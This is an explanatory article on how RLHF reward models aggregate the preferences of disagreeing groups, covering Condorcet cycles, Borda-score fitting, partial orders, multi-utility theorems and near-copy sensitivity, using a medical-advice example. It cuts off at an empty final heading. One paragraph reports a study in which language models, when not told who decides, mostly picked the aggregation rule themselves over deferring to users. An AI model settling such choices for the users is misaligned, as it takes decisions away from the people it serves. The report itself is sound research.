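# Representing the preferences of disagreeing groups without reducing them to one score

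## What does one score hide when groups disagree?

A standard way to shape an AI assistant's behavior with human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a program uses their choices to fit a reward model, a learned function that gives each answer one number. Further training then makes the assistant more likely to give answers that score well. One number per answer is a reasonable summary of people's views if they want roughly the same thing. But if they belong to groups that want different things, the number also sets a compromise between the groups, and nobody can tell from the number what the compromise was or who gave way.

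Social choice theory studies how the preferences of many people can yield one collective decision. It goes back to the 1780s, when the Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda wrote about voting. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argued in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that AI developers should use it to decide whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine the replies. Researchers have also explored alternatives to the single score, all of which build on a few older ideas about preference. These alternatives include rankings that leave some pairs of options unranked, separate scores for separate groups, and probability distributions over reward functions.

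### Preferences and utilities

A preference relation compares options two at a time, recording whether a person finds one at least as good as the other. A person strictly prefers A to B if they find A at least as good as B, but not the reverse. If they find each at least as good as the other, they are indifferent.

Most applications of preference theory assume completeness, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). This means that for any two options, a person finds at least one as good as the other. Economists usually also assume transitivity, which means that a person who finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, also finds A at least as good as C. Completeness is a stronger assumption than it seems, because a person who cannot rank two options need not be indifferent between them. The entry gives the example of someone who cannot say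 whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct.

A utility function replaces the comparisons with numbers, giving a higher number to whichever option the person strictly prefers and equal numbers to options she is indifferent between. When there are finitely many options, such a function exists exactly when the relation is complete and transitive, a result covered in the Columbia University graduate lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility*. With ordinal utility, only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2, 1 and 100, 2, 1 describe the same preferences. With cardinal utility, the sizes of the gaps also matter, and they are usually inferred from which gambles between the options the person would accept.

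A profile lists the preferences of every person or group concerned. An aggregation rule turns a profile into a collective result, such as a social ranking or a chosen option.

### Three groups and a medical question

Suppose a user asks an assistant a medical question on which experts disagree. The assistant can answer in full (A), answer with warnings (B), refer the user to a doctor (C) or refuse without explanation (D). Three stakeholder groups of equal size have views on what it should do. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that people who share a demographic label can differ a good deal, so giving each group one utility function is an idealisation. The groups' utilities are as follows.

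| Option | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: answer in full | 10 | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| B: answer with warnings | 7 | 10 | 2 | 19 |
| C: refer to a doctor | 3 | 6 | 9 | 18 |
| D: refuse without explanation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Group 1 ranks the options A, B, C, D. Group 2 ranks them B, C, A, D, and group 3 ranks them C, A, B, D. Group 3 puts the full answer above the one with warnings, perhaps because its members think that routine warnings make readers believe someone has checked the advice.

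Every group ranks D last. One option Pareto-dominates another when no group ranks it lower and at least one group ranks it higher, so A, B and C each dominate D. This also holds under the stricter definition in some texts, which requires every group to rank the dominant option higher. None of A, B and C dominates another, because for any two of them the groups disagree about which is better.

Majority voting does not settle the rest, because it produces a cycle. Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each majority is two thirds, so whichever answer the assistant gives, two thirds of the people would have preferred a particular other one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) opens with these same three rankings, which illustrate a paradox that Condorcet published in 1785. Although each group's preferences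 are consistent, the majority relation is complete but not transitive, so no utility function can represent it.

Only some disagreements produce cycles. If group 3 had ranked the options C, B, A, D, all three groups' rankings would fit on a line from less cautious to more cautious, with each group liking options less the further they lie from its favourite. B would then beat every rival. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that such "single-peaked" profiles never produce majority cycles. How often real groups avoid cycles is an empirical question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* reports that if all profiles are equally probable, cycles become more likely as the number of people and options grows, but that even small systematic departures from that assumption can make cycles much rarer.

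Adding up the utilities avoids the cycle. B wins with 19, followed by C with 18 and A with 16. This requires the large assumption that a point of utility means the same in every group. Even if that holds, B's total doesn't show that group 3 gets 2 from B but would get 9 from C, whose total is only one point lower. An option worth 6, 7 and 6 to the three groups would also total 19, so the totals alone can't distinguish it from B, even though it leaves no group far behind the others.

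### How comparisons become a reward

RLHF usually starts from less information than the table contains. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out the standard procedure. An annotator, the person who supplies feedback, sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. The developer collects many such choices from many annotators and assumes a formula that links them to hidden scores. The most common choice, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, is the Bradley–Terry model:

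P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) is the reward of answer A. The probability depends only on the gap between the two rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a gap of log 2 (about 0.69) gives two thirds, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

The developer then finds the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the sum of log(1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))) over all comparisons, which is logistic regression on differences in reward. A neural network computes r, so it can also score answers that no annotator has seen. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant to earn higher rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

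The formula uses the same r for everyone. If two thirds of annotators choose A over B, the fitted gap in r between A and B is log 2, and the model treats the remaining third of choices as random deviations from a shared standard. Conitzer and colleagues describe the assumption as a true reward function that human preferences reflect "up to noise". In the medical example, the disagreement is systematic, because groups 1 and 3 always choose A and group 2 never does. Yet the pooled data look the same as if every annotator had chosen A with probability two thirds.

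The noise assumption is right for some questions. Condorcet's jury theorem says that if jurors judge a matter of fact independently, and each is more likely right than wrong, a majority of them is more reliable than any one juror. Three jurors who are each right two thirds of the time reach a correct majority verdict about 74% of the time, and this figure approaches 100% as the jury grows. Pooling therefore removes errors on factual questions, such as whether a drug interacts with alcohol. The theorem doesn't apply to questions of value, such as whether an assistant should risk alarming a patient in order to inform her. Real labels reflect both errors and values. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, lists ambiguity, fatigue, task instructions and raters' expertise as influences on labels, alongside disagreement about values. A pooled win rate cannot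 separate these influences.

The cycle also prevents any single reward from fitting the data. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, work through a case with the same win rates as the medical example: two thirds for A over B, for B over C and for C over A. To match these rates, the gaps r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) would each have to equal log 2, so they would add up to 3 log 2, about 2.08. But the three gaps always add up to zero, because each reward is added once and subtracted once.

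The closest fit, by symmetry, gives A, B and C equal rewards and predicts an even split on every pair. (In general, the fit depends on Borda scores, the share of comparisons each answer wins.) Someone who saw only those rewards would think the three groups were indifferent between the answers, when in fact they feel strongly about them. The rewards also don't show B's narrow lead in the totals, because the comparisons don't record how much anyone prefers one answer to another.

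A larger reward model, or one that distinguishes answers more finely, does not remove the problem. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's avoidable error into two parts, one from treating different answers as the same and one from forcing inconsistent majorities into a single scale. They proved a lower bound for each. Under a mild assumption, a richer internal representation of the answers lowers the first bound but raises the second, because the added distinctions expose more cycles. In their experiments on synthetic data and three real preference datasets, the total error was often smallest at an intermediate level of detail. Skipping the reward model does not help either. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains the assistant directly on comparisons, still relies on an implicit reward and so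 has the same aggregation problem.

### Representing, aggregating and acting

Discussions of how to "aggregate human values" often treat three separate tasks as one. Representing disagreement means recording who prefers what. Aggregating it means applying a rule to that record to get a social ranking or score. Acting means deciding what the assistant will do when the user asks the question.

The table of utilities fully represents the medical example, even though the majority preferences form a cycle. A representation fails when it leaves something out or gets it wrong, and an average can easily hide both problems. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size, one of which favours an option with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. A model that swaps the two groups' probabilities predicts the correct overall rate of 0.5 but is off by 0.6 for each group.

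Combining preferences into one score requires choosing a rule, and the preferences do not determine which rule to use. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 voters rank three candidates and the same ballots produce a different winner under each of three rules. The Borda count, which awards points by rank, puts C first. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, elects A. Ranked pairs, which discards the narrowest majority in a cycle, elects B. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) made the related complaint that research on reward models had dealt almost exclusively with how to extend preferences to unseen answers, and had hardly addressed how to combine the preferences of people who disagree.

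The choice in the medical example also depends on the rule. Adding the utilities selects B. Choosing the best option for the worst-off group selects C, since the lowest utility is 1 under A, 2 under B and 3 under C. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, tested three language models on 1,200 cases in which two users had rated five options and these two rules picked different winners. Half of the ratings were synthetic and half came from real film reviews.

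When the prompt left open who should choose the rule, the models recommended a single option in 93% to 98% of cases. When the users kept that choice for themselves, the models set out the alternatives and asked in all but one of 3,600 responses. On a subset of the synthetic cases, all three models were told which rule to use and applied it without error. The models could therefore apply either rule or return the decision to the users, but without instructions they mostly made the decision themselves, and different models leaned towards different outcomes. Two users choosing a film is a very different situation from three groups disagreeing over medical advice, but the ratings in Du's cases were complete, so missing information about what people wanted cannot explain the result.

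Even after everyone has accepted a score, acting on it requires further decisions, such as how strongly to favour high-scoring answers. In the idealised version of RLHF that Halpern and colleagues analyse, the trained assistant gives each answer with a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(β × r), where r is the answer's reward and β sets how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose the reward is the average utility across the groups, 6.33 for B and 6 for C, and the assistant was equally likely to give either before training. With β at 1, it gives B 1.4 times as often as C after training. With β at 10, and the same utilities and rule for combining them, it gives B 28 times as often, and group 3 almost never gets the answer it wants.

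The well-known impossibility theorems of social choice concern aggregating preferences and acting on the result. Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem shows that no rule for turning any profile of individual rankings into a complete social ranking can meet a short list of plausible conditions. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem of the 1970s concerns rules that pick a single winner and the incentives people have to misreport their preferences. Conitzer and colleagues add that a result similar to Arrow's holds for rules that return only a winner or a set of acceptable options. No theorem of this kind prevents a developer from replacing one reward with three, one for each group. These results begin to apply when the assistant has to answer the user.

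## How can disagreement be represented without ranking everything?

A developer who does not want to choose a compromise between the groups can start by ranking only the pairs of options on which the groups agree. The result is a partial order, a transitive ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. (The technical literature often calls it a preorder if it allows ties.) This unanimity order places one option above another only when it Pareto-dominates the other, so in the medical example D ranks below A, B and C, which are unranked against one another. These three form the undominated set, the options that no other available option ranks above.

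The unanimity order discards almost everything else in the table of utilities. Groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, but group 3's objection leaves the pair unranked, and would even if group 3 were one person in a million. How much worse that person finds B than C also has no effect. Richer representations keep some of this information.

### What each representation keeps

A vector-valued reward gives each option one number per group. Each row of the utility table is such a vector, so B scores (7, 10, 2). One option ranks at least as high as another when none of its numbers is lower. The vectors show which group holds which view, and how strongly compared with that group's other views, but not how many people are in each group, so the developer has to store group sizes separately. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) recommends vectors for modelling a single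 person too, since one person's values can also conflict.

A multi-utility representation is a set of utility functions such that one option ranks at least as high as another exactly when every function in the set gives the first option at least as high a value as the second. The three groups' utility functions form such a set for the unanimity order. A set has no labels or duplicates, so it does not show which group has which function, and adding a fourth group with the same utilities as group 1 would leave it unchanged. The functions also need not be the utility functions of any actual group. Suppose one function gives A, B, C and D the values 3, 2, 1 and 0, and another gives them 1, 2, 3 and 0. Both place D last but order A, B and C in opposite ways, so they represent the same partial order as the groups' functions, even though no group ranks the answers C, B, A, D.

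A probability distribution over rankings would give each group's ranking a probability of one third. If group 1 grew to 80% of users, the probability of its ranking would rise to 0.8, whereas the vectors and the set of functions would stay the same. The distribution doesn't record how strongly people feel, unless it is over utility functions. Its probabilities can be read as shares of a population or as a description of one inconsistent person, as in the random-utility models that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention, in which a person maximises a utility that varies at random. More data can settle what an inconsistent person wants on balance, but not a disagreement between groups.

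A choice function takes any menu of options and returns the acceptable ones. *Choice functions based on sets of strict partial orders* (De Bock, 2020) describes two ways to build one. A developer can keep every option that is undominated in a single partial order, such as the unanimity order. Or the developer can use a separate order for each group and keep every option that is undominated in at least one of them. Both methods return A, B and C in the medical example.

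The two methods give different results if the developer adds a compromise, E, worth 6, 7 and 6 to the three groups. No option dominates E, so it joins the undominated set of the unanimity order. But the method that uses a separate order for each group rejects E because it is no group's favourite. De Bock calls this method conservative because it rejects an option only if every order does, yet here it rejects the only option that gives every group at least 6.

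E would be acceptable against A, B or C alone, because in each pair at least one group prefers it. It is rejected once B and C are on the menu together, because every group then prefers one of them to E. No single partial order can reproduce this, because a partial order rejects an option only when it ranks some single rival above it. De Bock proves more generally that, for options in a vector space, choice functions that satisfy a short list of axioms correspond to sets of partial orders, and that one order is enough if pairwise choices determine all the others. One axiom is that an option acceptable on a large menu stays acceptable on any smaller menu that contains it.

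| Representation | Medical example | Which group? | How many people? | How strongly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial order | A, B and C above D, other pairs unranked | No | No | No |
| Vector of utilities | B is (7, 10, 2), and so on | Yes | No, unless stored separately | Yes, within each group |
| Set of utility functions | The three groups' columns, without labels | No | No | Yes, within each function |
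| Distribution over rankings | One third on each group's ranking | No, unless labelled | Yes | No |
| Distribution over utility functions | One third on each group's column | No, unless labelled | Yes | Yes, within each function |
| Choice function | Returns A, B and C from the full menu | No | No | No |

### Unranked options and ties

A choice function returns A, B and C together both when the groups disagree about them and when everyone finds them equally good. A small improvement to one option distinguishes the two cases. If A and B are equally good, anything better than B must also be better than A. Suppose an editor fixes a clumsy sentence in B, the answer with warnings, and the new version, B+, is worth 0.1 more than B to every group. Groups 1 and 3 still prefer A to B+, while group 2 prefers B+. Since B+ is better than B but not ranked above A, A and B were unranked, not tied.

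A single reward cannot reproduce this pattern. The reward model that best fits the three groups' pairwise choices gives A, B and C equal scores. If it then scores B+ above B, it must also score B+ above A and C, so fixing one sentence would settle the dispute. Treating unranked options as interchangeable can also cause a problem when choices repeat, because an assistant could move from B+ to A and then from A to B, which every group finds worse than B+.

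Giving each option a range of scores does not work either. Suppose one option ranks above another exactly when its whole range lies higher. Let A and B be unranked against each other, and let A+ be a slightly improved A that is still unranked against B. A+ ranks above A, so its lowest score exceeds A's highest. A+ does not rank above B, so its lowest score is no more than B's highest, and B's highest must therefore exceed A's highest. The same reasoning about B+, a slightly improved B that is still unranked against A, shows that A's highest exceeds B's highest, which is a contradiction. Vectors avoid this because an improvement can raise every component a little.

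Philosophers dispute whether one person's values can leave options unranked. Joseph Raz imagined someone choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, but they do not seem equal either, because a slight improvement to the legal career would not make it better than the musical one. Ruth Chang named this the small-improvement argument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces versions about preferences back to the 1950s. John Broome thinks "better than" is vague in such cases, as "bald" is in borderline cases, so it is indeterminate which career is better or whether they are equal. His main argument relies on a principle that has attracted many counterexamples. Chang thinks the careers are comparable by a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". She imagines a series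 of sculptors, each slightly worse than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to someone clearly less creative than Mozart. If such a small difference between sculptors cannot make one comparable with Mozart and the other not, Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart too. Others hold that a ranking exists but we do not know it.

Whatever the outcome of this dispute, calling A and B unranked in the unanimity order means only that some group prefers A and another prefers B. The same mathematics can also represent some of the philosophical positions. Wlodek Rabinowicz analyses one option as better than another when a person is rationally required to prefer it, and two options as on a par when either preference is rationally permissible. The permissible rankings then replace the groups' rankings in the medical example. Rabinowicz also points out that vectors of numbers might still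 represent options that share no single scale.

The distinction between unranked and tied options affects how developers should collect data. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticizes current alignment procedures for forcing people to state a preference and not letting them answer that two options are incomparable. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, allow four replies: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equivalent, or they are incomparable. They note that people may choose "incomparable" because their values conflict or because the question is unclear, but their model covers only conflicting values.

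### When a suitable set of functions exists

*Partial Representations of Orderings* (Bosi, Estevan and Zuanon, 2024) credits Evren and Ok with proving that every partial order has a multi-utility representation. A simple construction shows why. For each option z, define a function that gives 1 to every option at least as good as z and 0 to the rest. If x is at least as good as y, then by transitivity x is at least as good as z whenever y is, so no function gives x a lower value than y. If x is not at least as good as y, the function for y gives y a 1 and x a 0. In the medical example, the functions are one that gives 1 only to A, one only to B, one only to C, and one that gives 1 to all four options.

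These functions reproduce the order but do not measure intensity, and with infinitely many options they may jump abruptly between similar ones. Evren and Ok (2011), in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, therefore asked when the functions can be continuous, so that similar options get similar utilities. They found the requirements "surprisingly weak", except when the set of functions must be finite. Ok (2002) had studied the finite case in *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation*. Its theorems cover preferences that are "not too incomplete", meaning roughly that there is a limit to how many options can all be unranked against one another. They also require, again roughly, that a countable collection of options can separate the rest.

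Strength of preference matters when people compare lotteries, which give each of several outcomes a stated probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if a person's preferences over lotteries are complete and meet a few other conditions, the person prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected value of a single utility function. Their central condition, independence, requires that mixing each of two lotteries with a third in the same proportion never changes how the two compare.

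Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, dropped completeness but kept transitivity, independence and a form of continuity. With finitely many outcomes, there is still a utility function that gives a higher expected value to any lottery the person strictly prefers, and equal values to lotteries between which the person is indifferent. But one lottery can have a higher value than another without being preferred to it. The groups' total utilities respect the unanimity order because they put D last, but they also put B above C, which the order leaves unranked, so the unranked pairs can't be recovered from the totals. Aumann (1964), in a correction to that paper, reported that another of its theorems was false as stated. It holds if finitely many linear functions define the preference order, or if the continuity condition is stronger.

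Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok obtained a representation that works in both directions in 2004. If a preference relation over lotteries is reflexive and transitive and satisfies independence and continuity, there is a set U of utility functions such that

lottery p is at least as good as lottery q exactly when E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U,

where E_p[u] is the expected value of u under p. Continuity here means that if a preference holds all along a converging sequence of lotteries, it also holds in the limit. The theorem covers outcomes that form a compact metric space, which includes any finite set. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, considered lotteries with finitely many possible results under a weaker continuity condition. The representation then exists whenever the set of outcomes is finite or countable, but can fail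 when it is uncountable. Written answers are finite strings of characters, so there are only countably many of them.

In the medical example, comparing lotteries reveals agreement that comparing the four answers alone does not. A coin toss between B and C has expected utilities of 5, 8 and 5.5 for the three groups, and a coin toss between A and D has 5, 0.5 and 3. Group 1 is indifferent between the two tosses and the other groups prefer the first, so the first ranks higher. If A were worth 20 to group 1 instead of 10, group 1 would prefer the toss between A and D and the groups would no longer agree, although group 1 would still rank the four answers in the same order.

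In the example, the toss between B and C is strictly better in the unanimity order, but group 1's function gives the two tosses equal values. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, observes that the 2004 theorem typically produces some functions with such ties, and characterises the preferences for which a compact set of functions can respect every strict preference. A developer who maximises a single function from the set may therefore choose an option that another option dominates.

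None of these sets can represent the majority cycle in the medical example, because any set of utility functions produces a transitive relation. A family of sets can represent the cycle. Leonetti proves that any reflexive relation over lotteries that satisfies independence can be represented by such a family, even if the relation is not transitive. One lottery ranks at least as high as another when every set in the family contains at least one utility function that gives it at least as high an expected utility. For majority rule among three groups of equal size, there are three sets, each containing the utility functions of one pair of groups, because at least two groups agree exactly when every pair includes a group that does.

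### Agreement as a cone

The 2004 theorem can be pictured geometrically. Moving from D to B changes the three groups' utilities by +7, +10 and +1, so everyone gains. Moving from C to B changes them by +4, +4 and −7, so group 3 opposes it. If two changes are agreed improvements, so are their sum and any positive multiple of either. A set with these properties is a convex cone. For the three groups, the cone contains every change that lowers no group's utility, and it is shaped like the corner of a room that extends forever.

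Each group's utility function rules out the changes that it scores as losses, so adding a group can remove rankings but never restore them. With group 1 alone, all six pairs of answers are ranked. Adding group 2 leaves four ranked pairs (B above C, and all three answers above D), and adding group 3 leaves three. A fourth group that preferred a refusal (D) to a full answer (A) would leave that pair unranked too. A developer can restore some rankings by ruling out extreme weightings of the groups, but this requires an assumption about how the groups' utilities compare.

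Adding a fourth group whose utilities were the average of group 1's and group 2's would not change the cone, because that group would approve of every change that both of them approve of. Doubling all of a group's utilities, or raising them all by a constant, would not change the cone either. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's set of functions is unique only up to changes of this sort (and limits of them). Preferences over lotteries therefore cannot show whether an intermediate group exists, or how one group's units compare with another's. Doubling group 3's utilities leaves the unanimity order the same but raises C's total to 27, compared with 21 each for A and B, so C replaces B as the option with the highest total.

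*Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal, 2025) builds a similar representation without lotteries, starting from the favourable moves between options. These moves form a cone, and the utility functions compatible with them form a second cone, called the dual cone. When there are finitely many options, one option is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the dual cone gives it at least as high a value. The smaller the cone of moves, the larger the dual cone. The unanimity order over the four answers contains only the moves from D to A, B and C, so its dual cone includes every function that gives no answer a lower value than D. These include infinitely many utility functions that no group holds, some of which give all four answers the same value.

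### How many functions are needed?

The order dimension of a partial order is the smallest number of complete rankings that agree on exactly the pairs it ranks. It is also the smallest number of components in a vector that reproduces the order. *The Complexity of the Partial Order Dimension Problem* (Felsner, Mustață and Pergel, 2015) gives a short proof that the two definitions are equivalent. An option's position in each ranking can serve as a component, and each component gives a ranking once ties are broken in a way that respects the order. The medical example has dimension two, because the rankings A, B, C, D and C, B, A, D are enough. No partial order on five or fewer options needs more than two rankings.

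Representing six options can require three component scores. Suppose an answer may include a warning, a list of sources and a referral, and consider the six answers with one or two of these features. Everyone agrees that adding a feature improves an answer, but they agree on nothing else. The answer with only a warning is then unranked against the one with sources and a referral, so some component must score the warning alone higher. Likewise, some component must score sources alone above a warning with a referral, and some component must score a referral alone above a warning with sources. These must be three different components, because any component that scores a warning alone above sources with a referral also scores a warning with a referral above sources alone, and the same reasoning applies to the other pairs.

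A single component cannot score a warning alone above sources with a referral and also score sources alone above a warning with a referral. It must score sources with a referral at least as high as sources alone, and a warning with a referral at least as high as a warning alone, so the warning would have to score higher than itself. The same contradiction arises if a component that meets either requirement must also score a referral alone above a warning with sources. The order therefore needs at least three components, and three are enough if each records whether an answer has a particular feature.

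Mathematicians call such a clash an alternating cycle. Finding the dimension means assigning each unranked pair to a component that reverses it, without creating a cycle within any component. *On the Order Dimension of Outerplanar Maps* (2009) treats this as a colouring problem in which t components suffice exactly when certain key pairs can be given t colours so that no alternating cycle has only one colour. With two colours, choosing a colour for one pair forces the colours of all the pairs that clash with it, then of the pairs that clash with those, so a program soon finds a valid colouring or a contradiction. With three colours, each clash still leaves a choice between two, so the number of combinations to try can grow exponentially. Checking for clashes between only two pairs at a time can also miss some cycles. *Order dimension beyond rank for simplicial hyperplane arrangements* (2026)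 notes that pairs with no such clash can still form a longer cycle.

Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 1982 that deciding whether three rankings suffice is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed set of three rankings quickly, but an efficient method for always finding one, or showing that none exists, would also solve a large class of other problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable. His proof converts the problem of colouring a network with three colours, so that no two linked points share a colour, into a question about order dimension. Felsner and colleagues showed that the problem stays NP-complete even when the options form only two layers and each is ranked against at most five others. They also cite other researchers' result that, under a standard assumption, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a useful approximation.

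A developer who knows the groups can avoid this problem by using one component per group. The problem arises for someone who sees only which pairs are ranked and wants to infer how many considerations produced those rankings. Drago and colleagues therefore assume that the designer knows the number of objectives when they learn vector rewards from comparisons. Even the exact dimension would not reveal the number of groups, since the medical example has three groups and a dimension of two.

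## What does pooled feedback lose about who disagrees?

To build any of these representations, a developer has to know what each group prefers, but most feedback datasets contain much less than that. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) point out in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that developers typically do not keep annotators' identities, so each person may contribute as little as one anonymous choice. Pooling these choices gives the developer a win rate for each pair of answers. This loses some information about the groups, and fitting one reward to the win rates loses more.

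### What the fitted reward measures

Suppose a developer knows P(x, y), the share of people who choose answer x over answer y, for every pair, and may give each answer any reward at all. The loss that the Bradley–Terry fit minimises is then

L(r) = −Σ P(x, y) log σ(r(x) − r(y)),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different answers and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)). At the minimum, the derivative of L with respect to each reward is zero. For answer x, this condition works out as

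Σ P(x, y) = Σ σ(r(x) − r(y)),

with both sums running over x's rivals. In other words, the fitted model predicts the right total of wins for each answer, though not necessarily against the right rivals.

The left side, divided by the number of rivals, is x's Borda score. Adding one half to both sides, as if x had also tied with itself, turns the right side into f(r(x)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(y)) over all answers y, including x. This function is the same for every answer and always increases with t, so one answer has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

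Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on scoring tournaments. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) stated the result for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They were studying "hidden context", which is anything that affects a choice but is missing from the data, such as who is choosing. Shirali and colleagues (2025) showed in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that direct preference optimization also follows the Borda count.

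In the medical example, A wins two thirds of its comparisons with B, one third of those with C and all of those with D, for an average win rate of 2/3. B and C also average 2/3, so the fitted reward rates all three as equally good. (D never wins, so its reward would fall without limit. Developers prevent this with a small penalty on extreme rewards, which does not change the order.) A population that disliked D but was indifferent between the other three would get the same rewards, because win rates of 1/2, 1/2 and 1 also average to 2/3.

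The two populations have different win rates, so in this case the information is lost when the reward is fitted, not when the feedback is pooled. No reward, however flexible, can reproduce the majority cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) finds that the chance of a cycle among three answers stays above a fixed level if preferences are random, which real ones are not.

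Many developers simplify the data further by recording only which answer the majority chose. Halpern and colleagues note that the fitted reward then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. A, B and C each win two contests, so they tie again.

### How near-copies change the winner

An answer's Borda score depends on which other answers it is compared with. Suppose the sample also contains A′, a paraphrase of A that every group ranks next to A, with people split evenly over which of the two is better. C now easily beats two answers instead of one, and B is likely to lose to two. Adding the compromise answer E, worth 6, 7 and 6 to the three groups, changes the scores differently.

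| Answer | Original sample | With A′ added | With E added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Added answer | – | 0.63 | 0.67 |

Adding A′ to the sample makes C win, although nobody's preferences have changed. The fitted reward for C is about 0.34 higher than for B. If the assistant was equally likely to give either answer before training, with β at 10 it would give C about 29 times as often as B afterwards. Each copy helps whichever answer beats the original, so copying B instead would make A win, and copying C would make B win. Language models usually write the candidate answers, and they tend to produce many versions of whatever they are most likely to write, so the number of versions of an answer may have little to do with what people want.

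More attractively, the Borda count favours answers many people find acceptable, as the last column illustrates. E ties for first place without being any group's favourite. But it doesn't beat B, which is worth only 2 to group 3.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that the standard fit is sensitive to near-copies and proposed a remedy. They weight each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the sample. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of the two answers' weights. In their illustration, the space is a square with answers at three of its corners, one of which has a weight of 0.375. When they add a near-copy of that answer, its weight falls to 0.025 and the copy gets 0.395, while the other two weights change by less than 0.04. In the medical example, splitting A's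 weight between A and A′ brings A, B and C back to a tie.

Procaccia and colleagues also tested the method on descriptions of Paris, using a language model to play three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard fit gave romance the highest average reward in the original data, but art came top once the data included near-copies. The weighted fit gave roughly the same rewards both times. They say the test does not show how common the problem is in practice.

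The remedy also assumes that people value similar answers similarly, so it depends on how the developer measures similarity. A full answer and the same answer with a warning may share nearly all their words, so a measure based on wording could treat A and B as near-copies, even though group 2 scores them 1 and 10.

### Different populations, same comparisons

A developer who kept every pairwise win rate and never fitted a reward could still be unable to tell who disagrees. Suppose half of the people rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, as it would if half ranked them B, A, C and half C, A, B. B, the answer with warnings, is everybody's second choice in the first population, but in the second it is the best answer for half of the people and the worst for the rest.

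Asking people to pick the best of three answers separates these populations, because one never picks B and the other picks it half the time. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result for a model in which people's utilities may be correlated, so that those who like one answer tend to like or dislike another. Best-of-three choices can identify these correlations, but pairwise choices cannot.

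Pooled comparisons can also hide how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Suppose that 80% of people slightly prefer A to B and choose it 60% of the time, while the other 20% strongly prefer B and choose A only 10% of the time, so A wins 50% of comparisons overall. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the majority's utility gap is 0.41 in favour of A and the minority's is 2.20 in favour of B, so B has the higher average utility. Reversing everyone's preferences would give A the higher average utility, but A would still win 50% of comparisons. Procaccia and colleagues prove that even with only two people, two answers and unlimited data, any method's estimate of the average reward can be arbitrarily far off.

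Group sizes are just as hard to recover. A 65% win rate for A could come from two equal groups that choose A 90% and 40% of the time, or from three quarters of people choosing it 80% of the time and the other quarter choosing it 20% of the time. The position paper *Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) argues that when subgroups have conflicting preferences, no amount of pooled pairwise data can reveal both the sizes of the subgroups and what each one wants.

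The paper simulates two subgroups with opposite preferences over five attributes. The reward model fitted to their pooled choices gave every attribute a weight close to zero. Its mean squared error was 0.008 on the pooled choices but 0.06 to 0.07 within the subgroups. Methods that fit a distribution of reward functions to pooled win rates, such as the one Shapira, Xiong and Singh describe in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, have the same ambiguity because many distributions can match the same rates.

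### What a second question reveals

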